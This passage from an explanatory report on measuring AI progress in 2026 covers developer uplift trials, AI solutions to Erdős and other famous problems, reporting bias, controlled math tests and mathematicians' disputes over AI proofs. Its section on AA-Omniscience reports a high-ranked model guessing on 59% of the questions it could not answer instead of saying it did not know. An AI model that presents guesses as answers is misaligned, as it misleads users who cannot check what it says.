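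METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without it. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. Pay of $50 an hour, down from $150, may also have discouraged developers from taking part. The returning developers had gone from a measured slowdown to a probable speed-up in about a year, but the size of the change is uncertain.

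METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) avoided the problem of withheld tasks by giving all participants the same task. They had eight hours to make a script for training an AI model run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot had no group working without AI, so its result can't be compared with the 19% slowdown. It also tested only one optimisation task with an easily measured result, the kind of work on which AI tends to do best.

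### A high ranking and a high rate of guessing

An AI system can rank near the top overall and still be unreliable in one important way. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on its overall index. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) also reports the model's results on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. At its highest effort setting, the model guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, instead of saying that it didn't know.

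The 59% is a share of the questions the model didn't answer correctly, not of all the answers it gave. Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the other 40. It gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 questions, so about 28% of the answers it gives are wrong. A more cautious model might answer only 50 correctly but guess wrongly on 10% of the rest. It would give five wrong answers, or 9% of the answers it gives. The first model answers more questions correctly, but a user who can't check the answers might prefer the second.

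When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that most tests encourage guessing because they do not penalise wrong answers. Its main score for the test therefore penalises them. It added that failed attempts do less harm in some other work, such as coding, where a programmer can try something and see whether it runs. A low rate of guessing alone does not put a model first. Artificial Analysis lists a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest rate, at 1%, but GPT-6 Astra has the best main score.

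### Google DeepMind's two statements

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. On 29 November The News International reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

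The October statement rests on internal measurements. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the lab's index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, but the lab attributed that to more computing power and organisational investment. Outsiders can't check these figures, and a steady index might not yet reflect a recent change. Kavukcuoglu's statement is a judgment about causes. He may have had newer results in mind, but his claim gives outsiders less to test.

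The two statements could still both be true. Suppose researchers working alone used to raise the index by 10 points a year, but would now manage only 7 because the easy improvements have run out. If AI adds the other 3, the index rises no faster than before, yet AI accounts for 30% of the gains. The October figures are better evidence about whether progress has accelerated. To judge how much AI contributed, outsiders would need an estimate of how fast the lab would have progressed without it.

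METR tried to assess AI's effect on research at Anthropic, with access to internal evidence. Newsroom America summarises the result as a claim that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very unsure how to combine it.

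## The view that the public sees a selected set of successes

Outsiders seldom know how often AI systems fail, so they can't calculate a success rate. Companies and hobbyists announce the problems that their AI systems solve and usually say nothing about the rest. This tendency is called reporting bias. It can occur without dishonesty, since someone whose chatbot fails to solve a problem has nothing to announce.

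If people know that an AI system solved 20 problems but not how many it attempted, they can't tell whether it succeeds 80% of the time or 2%. Experts make their own guesses, as Ines and Ruth did in the earlier example, and so draw different conclusions from the same announcement. If this view is right, many disputes about AI would shrink once developers published their failures.

### The record on Erdős problems

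Paul Erdős's problems are a good test of this view because Thomas Bloom's website tracks them publicly. By August 2026 it listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine. A few are famous and the subject of many papers. Others were obscure and forgotten until the website revived them.

The first widely publicised claim was wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that the model had found existing papers he had not known about. His website listed a problem as "open" if he knew of no solution. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) notes that in previous years, AI's extra power seemed to come from finding long-forgotten proofs.

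The claim on Christmas morning 2025 failed for the same reason. Kevin Barreto, the undergraduate who posted it, admitted that he had made this mistake twice. By 4 January 2026, he and his friend Liam Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, which is about when certain numbers are divisible by others. This time nobody could find an earlier solution.

Some researchers also began to publish failures. In January a team led by Google DeepMind reported running its Gemini model on 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open. The model found new solutions to four, a rate of 0.6%, and old, forgotten solutions to nine more. A public database of language models' attempts at the problems, including failures, showed a success rate of about 1% to 2%. The DeepMind agent that solved 9 of 353 problems in May had a rate of 2.5%.

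Even that count depends on how a problem is defined. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the 353 were formal statements, some of them parts or variants of the same problem. The nine successes belonged to seven problems, and only four of those were unambiguously solved.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, one of the best-known Erdős problems. The model succeeded in about half of its attempts at the problem, but OpenAI had a reason to measure that rate only because the model had solved it. That rate can't show how often the model would solve other famous problems.

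On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results from an unreleased model called Astra, including solutions to three Erdős problems. A commenter on Understanding AI guessed that these were at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures the company had tried, which would mean it had tried at least 200. The commenter admitted that there was no good evidence for this rate, but noted that OpenAI's Noam Brown had mentioned failed attempts, including on the Millennium Prize Problems.

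### Why a low success rate still produces many announcements

Suppose an AI system has a 2% chance of solving each of 1,000 open problems. It should solve about 20 of them. The total would usually fall between 12 and 29, and the chance of no successes is about two in a billion. If the developers publish one solution a week, the public will read about a new success every week for nearly five months. Every announcement will be true, but the public won't read about the roughly 980 failures.

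A system that attempted only 25 problems and solved 80% of them would produce the same 20 announcements. The public therefore can't tell from the number of announcements whether a system is excellent or nearly always fails.

An average of 2% also doesn't apply to every problem. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 problems are fairly easy and the system solves 15% of them, while the other 900 are hard and it solves 0.5%. The expected total is 15 + 4.5, or about 20 again. But a mathematician who gives the system one of the hard problems should expect it to succeed about once in 200 attempts, which is a quarter of the average rate of once in 50.

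Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Quanta Magazine that AI models were very good at searching big lists of problems for easy ones. He described their early results as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

Reporting bias may also help explain why most of the new results before May 2026 came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public chatbots. That surprised Bloom, because several companies were working on the problems with more advanced models. But a large crowd can make many attempts, and the people who fail don't have to report it.

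### Tao's critique

In a 2026 lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao argued that most of the evidence about AI's mathematical ability had not come from controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom summarise four shortcomings that he identified:

1. People announce successes and not failures, so outsiders don't know the success rate.
2. They often leave out how many attempts they made and how much computing power they used, so outsiders don't know what a solution cost.
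3. They have not published the prompts and conversations behind the results, so a skilled mathematician may have steered the AI towards the answer.
4. Much of the solution may already have been in the literature, and so in the model's training data.

Epoch AI, where Tom Adamczewski works, adds that nobody was systematically giving different models the same problems, so the announcements did not show which model was best or when models could first solve such problems.

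Human help can be easy to miss. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to write prompts that made the problem seem easier. Such a prompt may contain no mathematics, but someone still had to discover that it worked.

A model's output can also overlap with the literature to different degrees, from repeating a proof in its training data to combining known techniques in a new way, as mathematicians often do. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts may need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

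### Epoch AI's controlled test

FrontierMath Erdős is Epoch AI's attempt to fix these issues. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. He looked for the most interesting and apparently difficult ones, where a solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal, and set no upper limit on difficulty. Bloom admits that the choice was personal. For example, seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, a favourite topic of his and Erdős's.

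An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access and no human help, but it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

Epoch AI tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 solved none.

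With only 68 conjectures, these scores are imprecise. By a standard calculation, two successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%, and a model with a true rate of 4% would still have about a 6% chance of scoring zero. Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets or different software. These show more clearly where its successes came from:

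| Conjecture | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| #74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Still open | 0 of 172 | None |

GPT-6 Astra solved the first two conjectures every time, while the other four models failed on both, so its lead over them was probably not luck. It failed to solve most of the rest in two to five attempts each. Its 3% score therefore doesn't mean that it had a 3% chance on every conjecture. Someone who heard only about the successes would not know that the whole effort cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved conjecture.

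In the original run, $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate imply roughly $10,000 per solution, which Adamczewski and Bloom suggest may be modest for an important open problem. They conclude that the ability is both new and limited.

### First Proof

*For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports that mathematicians set up another test, First Proof, partly to regain control of the story that technology companies were telling about AI and mathematics. The test uses questions that mathematicians have recently answered in their own research but have not published, rather than open problems. Every problem therefore has a solution, and referees have a human proof to compare with the AI's.

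The first batch, in February 2026, was an informal experiment. Anyone could take part, and the organisers did no formal grading. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter test. Contributors supplied ten problems from different fields, each with a proof of at most eight pages. The organisers ran all the AI systems themselves, allowed no human help after the start, and gave each system up to 24 hours.

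Four systems took part. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Teams from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, from the University of California, Los Angeles, and from Princeton entered systems that called publicly available models repeatedly and had them check the work. Thirty specialists graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them, with two or three referees for each. (One system produced nothing for one problem because of a technical fault.)

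Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that passed, meaning it was essentially flawless or needed only minor corrections. One system solved a problem about random processes with a new approach that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry that had taken Larry Guth, the mathematician who contributed it, about two weeks of part-time work.

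The seven is a combined total that counts a problem if any of the four systems passed it. Individually, the best system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, scored six or seven out of ten, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro scored four or five, according to Howlett (2026) in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The scores are ranges because some answers were on the border between needing minor and major corrections.

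Cost changes the comparison between those two systems. The ETH Zurich and Aarhus system cost $3,186 to run, or roughly $450 to $530 per problem passed. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117, or $23 to $29 per problem passed. The more expensive system's attempt at the geometry problem cost $951 and failed.

Even unpublished problems can overlap with the literature. Richard Schwartz had solved a problem about paper Möbius bands several years earlier, and he contributed a variant of it. He expected a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof to solve the variant fairly quickly, while one who didn't might need years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his proof. Some solutions reused his labels, and two of the three did not cite his paper. The result is good evidence that AI can find and adapt a relevant argument, but weak evidence that it could have invented one.

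First Proof published failures as well as successes, and people still assessed AI differently. The organisers said the results showed "genuine capability". Nature reported that the models had not matched top mathematicians' problem-solving skills. Howlett described AI as a useful but deeply flawed assistant. These judgments are compatible, but hidden failures can't explain their different emphasis. Even if full reporting settled the success rate, people could still disagree about how good it is.

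### What selection cannot explain

Selection best explains reported successes when the pool of problems is large and some of them are easy. A company can search a thousand obscure questions for one that happens to suit its model. Selection would be a much weaker explanation for solving a problem as famous as the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, because there are few such problems and many able people have already tried to solve them.

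Suppose a model without deep mathematical ability has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving any given famous problem, and its developer tries it on 100 of them. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%, so a sceptic could reasonably attribute a single success to luck. If the attempts are independent, the chance of three or more successes is less than 1 in 6,000. To explain three successes by selection, a sceptic has to assume either many more attempts than there are famous problems or a higher chance of solving each one, which concedes much of the ability in dispute.

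The record now includes several such successes. Bloom has long criticised the use of his website as a benchmark because so many of its problems are obscure, but he calls the AI solutions to the unit distance problem and two other famous Erdős problems a "watershed moment". OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow followed in September. In November Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with help from internal Claude models.

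By July 2026, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* had called AI's results an "existence proof" that AI could make highly significant contributions to mathematical research, even though several questions remained. Unreported failures don't disprove that AI can make such contributions.

Selection can still affect what people infer from a famous solution. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a famously difficult problem may need only a small change to an existing method. If a few famous problems have such a shortcut, AI will probably solve those first, and its early successes would then overstate how well it will do on the rest. The Riemann hypothesis proof involved a mathematician, so it is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone.

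Controlled tests can also understate what a model can do. The $300 limit on each attempt in FrontierMath Erdős kept one of GPT-6 Astra's most notable results out of its score. During the main run, the model disproved Conjecture #1, a problem from 1931 about how large the numbers in a set have to be if every group of them has a different sum. Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem. The attempt cost $405, running past the limit because Epoch AI had calculated costs using an older model's prices. Epoch AI later removed any success that had cost more than $300. A laboratory trying to solve a famous problem would have no reason to stop at that amount.

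The Lean requirement can also lower scores. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money before it finishes a version that Lean accepts, especially if Lean's library lacks standard results the argument needs. Adamczewski and Bloom say that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability for this reason.

The choice of problems has a similar effect. By August 2026, DeepMind's teams, OpenAI and many hobbyists had spent months on Bloom's list. He could choose only problems they had left unsolved, so the test excluded the problems AI had done best on. First Proof's organisers also tried candidate problems on several public models beforehand and kept none that those models could solve. Excluding such problems makes sense in a test of AI's limits, but the scores are a poor guide to how often AI would solve a typical research problem.

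First Proof also admitted only publicly available models, although Howlett reports that companies' internal efforts had done far better than their public models in the February pilot. FrontierMath Erdős did include GPT-6 Astra before its release, but on a small budget. Outsiders therefore have to choose between careful tests that restrict the systems or the budget and companies' own accounts of what their internal systems did on budgets that outsiders may not know.

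### Counting the most-discussed problems

Another way to estimate what share of problems AI can solve is to start with a list of problems and count how many it has solved, regardless of who used it or what it cost. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months before early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

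The list avoids the simplest kind of reporting bias, because no company chose the 100 problems and the result includes the 68 that remain unsolved as well as the 32 that were solved. A sceptic can't explain the result by saying that the solved problems were obscure, because the ranking selects problems that mathematicians write about.

Gowers found a lucky counterexample easier to imagine than a lucky proof, so if AI's successes were mostly luck, counterexamples should be unusually common among them. But djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against the narrower view that the public sees mostly lucky successes.

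djbinder drew up the list after the successes, which creates other risks. An analyst who already knows the results can choose a ranking method, a cut-off or a period that makes them look more impressive. Mentions can also be circular, since a solution to a problem prompts new papers about it. If the count includes those papers, the solution itself helps to move the problem up the list. But a few months of papers should matter little for problems that mathematicians have discussed for decades, and no choice of dates is likely to produce this large a change. At the previous record pace, six months would have brought two solutions, not 32.

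A second list offers a partial check. ProofAtlas's *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, using language models to compare them in pairs, and keeps each edition fixed after publication. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October 2026 release covered 90 of these 500 problems, or 18%. The release gave full or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 problems the company had tried. ProofAtlas's ranking does not depend on mentions in papers, but it does depend on language models' opinions of what matters, and ProofAtlas says it is not an expert consensus.

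Neither list supplies the other information that Tao found missing. djbinder's count includes problems that people solved with heavy AI assistance, so it doesn't measure what AI can do alone. It also gives the total number of problems but not the number of attempts. Each of the 32 counts the same whether a laboratory solved it on its first try or its five-hundredth. The 32% therefore can't be compared directly with GPT-6 Astra's 3%, which came from one model, one attempt per conjecture and a small budget.

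Fame also affects which successes the public sees, because companies gain the most publicity from famous problems and so probably spend the most on them. A mathematician with an ordinary research question will not have a laboratory's full computing budget. AI may solve such questions more often, because they are easier, or less often, because nobody pays for thousands of attempts. First Proof's problems are closer to ordinary research questions, and the best public system in June 2026 solved six or seven of ten.

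## The view that experts agree on the result and differ on what matters

A complete record of AI's attempts would show how often it solves open problems, but people could still disagree about whether a solution is worth having. Mathematics in the autumn of 2026 is a good place to study this disagreement because software can check a proof line by line. Doubt about the result can't explain why experts who accept a checked proof still reach opposite verdicts on it.

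On this view, experts usually disagree because they want different things from mathematics. This explains some of the disputes of 2026 well, but others are about facts that somebody could look up or forecasts that can be checked later.

### The proofs of September and October

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that a flow under a smooth outside force can start out smooth and then "blow up", reaching infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the computing cost in the millions of dollars.

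On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. Leech and colleagues report that the company claimed to have fully solved 63% of the problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%. It supplied a complete proof in Lean for 42% of the problems. Within four days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

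A Lean proof removes doubt about the statement as written in Lean. People still have to confirm that this is the statement mathematicians care about, and by 10 October nobody had done so for the whole release. The check is easy for some results, including perhaps the most striking, the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", whose Lean statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition from Lean's library.

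That result concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. These zeros lie in a strip one unit wide, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line. Before October, mathematicians could exclude them only from a narrowing sliver at each edge. OpenAI's model excluded them from an eighth of the strip on each side, which means that the number of primes below *x* differs from its predicted value by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). There are roughly 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below 10⁸⁰, and the prediction can be off by about 10⁷⁰. The full hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge proved in November with Claude models, reduces that error to about 10⁴⁰.

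### Four verdicts

Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said that one of the October proofs would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). In *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) lists several of the release's results on percolation, the study of how random connections link up, that he had tried and failed to prove in the 1990s and early 2000s.

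Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, welcomed the results and called 6 October one of the biggest days in mathematical history in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). He also wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better within mathematics and, with much more at stake, in how fast they develop AI and how they prevent a catastrophe.

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration on 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. Tao (2026), who also signed it, gives the full text and the names in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields. They object to companies using those problems as a benchmark, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They argue that a solution to a famous problem used to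 be a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until a student could learn it from a textbook. They say AI companies often rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new ideas or cited the earlier work. They fear that producing "true/false" statements ever faster could destroy fertile ground. A week later, the declaration had over 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

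The fourth and harshest verdict came from the Association for Human Mathematics (2026), which launched in September and whose members publicly promise not to work for AI companies or publish AI-generated text. In its *Statements* (2026), the association condemned the October release, writing that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." It rejected OpenAI's claim that the release advances the subject and called publishing over 700 files at once a show of power. The association did not concede that the proofs were correct, describing the papers as "purporting" to contain solutions, but its objections would apply even if every proof were right.

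### Whether a proof that nobody understands is progress

The day after the October release, Aaronson wrote that people apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. One of them proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even slightly better approximations are out of practical reach. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and complained of irrelevant citations. But when she asked OpenAI's Astra for two of the key claims, it assembled them from statements scattered through the paper. She also thought the proof introduced "a completely new bizarre code" and that people had a lot to learn from it.

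AI proofs vary widely in this respect. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) describes how Liam Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro an Erdős problem that had been unsolved for 60 years. The model found a proof less than a page long, using an approach mathematicians had not taken. Jared Lichtman of Stanford University called it a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea of a book in which God keeps the most elegant proofs. Alpöge's November proof is at the other extreme. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that it covers a generalised form of the hypothesis and comes with 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading them at one line per second without a break would take 201 days.

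How readable a proof is, and how soon people will understand it, are factual questions. François Charton, an engineer at the start-up AxiomMath, told Physics World that Lean can be a bridge in both directions, so that AI could turn a formal proof back into language a mathematician can follow. There is good evidence that AI can turn human proofs into formal ones. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior': Elite mathematicians clash over OpenAI's 'solution' to million-dollar math problem* notes that AI systems have formally verified two human proofs that had earned Fields Medals. Moshkovitz's session with Astra is a small piece of evidence for the other direction, which matters for understanding.

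Whether a proof counts as progress before anyone understands it is a question about values. Imagine a machine that correctly labels any mathematical statement "true" or "false" without explaining why. Two people could agree on every fact about this machine and still value it differently. An engineer who needs to know whether an algorithm always works would get nearly everything she wants from it, but a mathematician who wants to know why the algorithm works would get almost nothing.

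Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, challenges the medallists in his reply on Proofs and Prompts. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, is spread over thousands of pages and decades of work, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. A defender of the declaration could answer that each part of that proof had a human author who understood it, which is not true of a proof an AI system has just produced.

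W. T. Gowers (2026) disagrees with the declaration for a different reason. *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* describes a spectrum from mathematicians who want above all to solve problems, and value understanding as a means, to those who want above all to understand, and value problems as a means. Gowers thinks both temperaments have been good for the subject and did not want to tell a large share of his colleagues, or himself, that theirs was wrong. He agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11, he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, which later helped him understand that topic much better.

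Some of the apparent disagreement over values is about what will happen next. Aaronson also wants to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics. He knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them breaks a barrier from the 1960s by speeding up the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, but by the formula he gives, it would save about a third of a trillionth of the work on a billion inputs. He still expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 solutions would find many uses for them, some of them practical. The medallists fear that the sheer number of results will gradually weaken the community that works to understand them.

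Evidence could eventually settle that part of the dispute. Mathematicians can see whether people simplify the AI proofs, teach them and reuse their ideas, and whether students still learn to do research. There is little such evidence so far. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had found one follow-up paper to the quasi-Riemann result and four papers in OpenAI's own release that cite it.

### Whether mathematicians moved the goalposts

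An enthusiast might suspect that mathematicians began to stress the importance of understanding only once AI could solve their problems. Aaronson (2026) makes a similar complaint about AI sceptics in general in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*.

The timing supports the mathematicians, because the emphasis on understanding predates the unit distance disproof and what followed. Gowers first described his spectrum in an essay a quarter of a century ago, and it already included people who put understanding first. The former mathematician David Bessis argued for understanding over theorems in April 2026.

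Mathematicians' own behaviour fits the declaration less well. In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, a response to the declaration, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) points out that mathematicians themselves chose the Millennium problems and put prizes on them. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Pachter (2026) agrees that the AI companies' goals are misaligned with understanding, but says the same of the mathematical community, which in his view has not nurtured its students and ideas with great care.

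In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis writes that his brightest idea was never published in a journal. Its real innovation was a set of definitions, which later appeared in a 700-page book by other mathematicians. His standing rose because of a more tedious paper, in which he used one of those definitions to solve a classical problem.

Individual mathematicians valued understanding before AI arrived, but the profession gave its largest rewards for solutions. This caused little trouble while solving a famous problem nearly always required new ideas. With AI, a solution may no longer bring understanding, much as AI can pass the bar exam without being able to practise law.

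That possibility also makes Kontorovich's Fields Medal comparison a weaker guide to how the model reached the result, though the comparison is still a fair measure of how much the result matters. A medal-worthy result is good evidence of deep new ideas when a person produces it, but AI might reach the same result with fewer of them. Leech and colleagues tentatively rate the originality of the quasi-Riemann proof as "nothing much", because the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The number theorist Frank Calegari, whom they quote, was more impressed by the outcome, which nobody had imagined proving without also proving the full hypothesis.

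### How much of the work was the AI's own

The Navier–Stokes proof also led to a different dispute, over whether OpenAI had used other researchers' unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the problem with Anthropic's Alpöge. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI took advantage of leaked details of their research. Buckmaster says the company took up the method after hearing about their work. He also asked whether drafts he had given to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, could have helped train the model. OpenAI denies that it saw the work and says Buckmaster's prompts in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026).

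These are factual questions, and the two alleged routes would have different implications. If OpenAI's staff had only heard that a certain method was promising, the agents would still have had to find the proof, but the hint could have saved them a lot of work. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours add up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century. Suppose there were 20 equally promising methods, only one of them worked, and each took that long to test. Without a hint, OpenAI would on average have had to test about ten of them, which would take around nine million agent-hours. The hint would have reduced that by about 90%.

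If the model had trained on Buckmaster's drafts, the proof would be weaker evidence of its ability, and weaker still the closer the drafts were to a complete proof. OpenAI's training records and dated copies of the drafts could mostly settle whether the model trained on them and how complete they were, but outsiders have neither.

According to Tao's blog, on 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof, in which the blow-up needs no outside force. The proof makes it more plausible that they had valuable ideas in September. It can't show what those ideas were or whether they reached OpenAI, because more than ten weeks had passed and the two had strong AI models of their own.

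Even if Buckmaster is entirely right, his unpublished work can't account for the October release, which covered hundreds of unrelated problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of those results, according to OpenAI, came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. That suggests little human steering, but the evidence comes mainly from the company. OpenAI published prompts for only ten of the results, with summaries of the model's reasoning instead of the full record. It also says its standard procedure did not produce the quasi-Riemann proof.

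### Who deserves credit, and who gets a say

People can agree on who contributed what to a result and still disagree about how much credit each contributor deserves. The Unique Games proof, for instance, depends on the computer scientist Subhash Khot, who posed the conjecture; earlier researchers whose techniques the model used; the people who built the model; and whoever eventually makes the proof readable.

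Practices for crediting AI already differ. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) reports that the Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. These are choices about what credit is for. Someone who sees credit as a reward that encourages people to do research has little reason to give Claude any, but someone who sees it as a record of where an argument came from may have good reason to.

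The Association for Human Mathematics raises another question about values, which is whether mathematicians should have a say in who works on their problems. Aaronson calls the idea that nobody should solve open problems with AI "totally untenable". He argues that it serves the career interests of some mathematicians and not the public, and that anyone, even a hated corporation, may try to solve a mathematical problem. Careers are a real concern, and Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed graduate students and postdocs because they have the most at stake personally. Aaronson also makes the factual argument that a ban could not be enforced, because anyone with an ordinary subscription will soon have the same capabilities.

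The two sides also describe the same advice differently. OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of nine mathematicians. The association says that the group's first statement opened by asking AI companies not to test advanced problems on internal models. Aaronson writes that OpenAI released the results on the group's recommendation. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* makes the narrower claim that the group's advice informed how the company released them, and adds that it is important to keep testing internal models on mathematics. All three accounts could be accurate if the group opposed such tests but advised on how to publish existing results.

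### Whether mathematicians form two camps

Mathematicians can support limits on AI without doubting its abilities. *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) reported on 2 June on the Leiden Declaration, the first big declaration of 2026, which proposes rules to keep AI from overpowering people in mathematics. Someone who thought AI's abilities were mostly hype would have little reason to fear being overpowered.

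Terence Tao is hard to place in either camp. He has criticised the selective reporting of AI's successes. In September he signed a text stating that AI models had improved dramatically at mathematics and that AI could enhance and accelerate genuine understanding, but that the companies' push to solve problems was harming mathematics. His blog has published both Gowers's reasons for not signing and the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), although hosting a guest post does not mean he agrees with it.

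Tao also supports an open letter in which 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society warn about the existential risk from AI. He could not sign it because he has collaborated with the AI industry, as he explains in his note introducing Green (2026), *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*. Ben Green argues there that mathematicians can see from AI's success in mathematics, without relying on company hype, how worrying the speed of development is.

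Other people also don't fit the supposed division. Martin Hairer signed the September declaration and then joined the advisory group that OpenAI consults. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) explains that OpenAI's response to the declaration prompted the group's creation, but that its members take no payment and are free to criticise the company. Gowers, who did not sign, belongs to the same group.

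The two-camps picture combines the question of how capable AI is at mathematics with the question of whether the companies are using that capability well. Tao, Hairer, Gowers and Aaronson all consider AI highly capable at mathematics, and they differ by degrees on whether the companies are using it well. The Association for Human Mathematics comes closest to being a camp, since it asks members for public promises and has urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Gowers wrote in September that he feared the community might become bitterly divided, and he made clear that he was not joining an opposing side by not signing.

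## The view that experts start from different pictures of how the world changes

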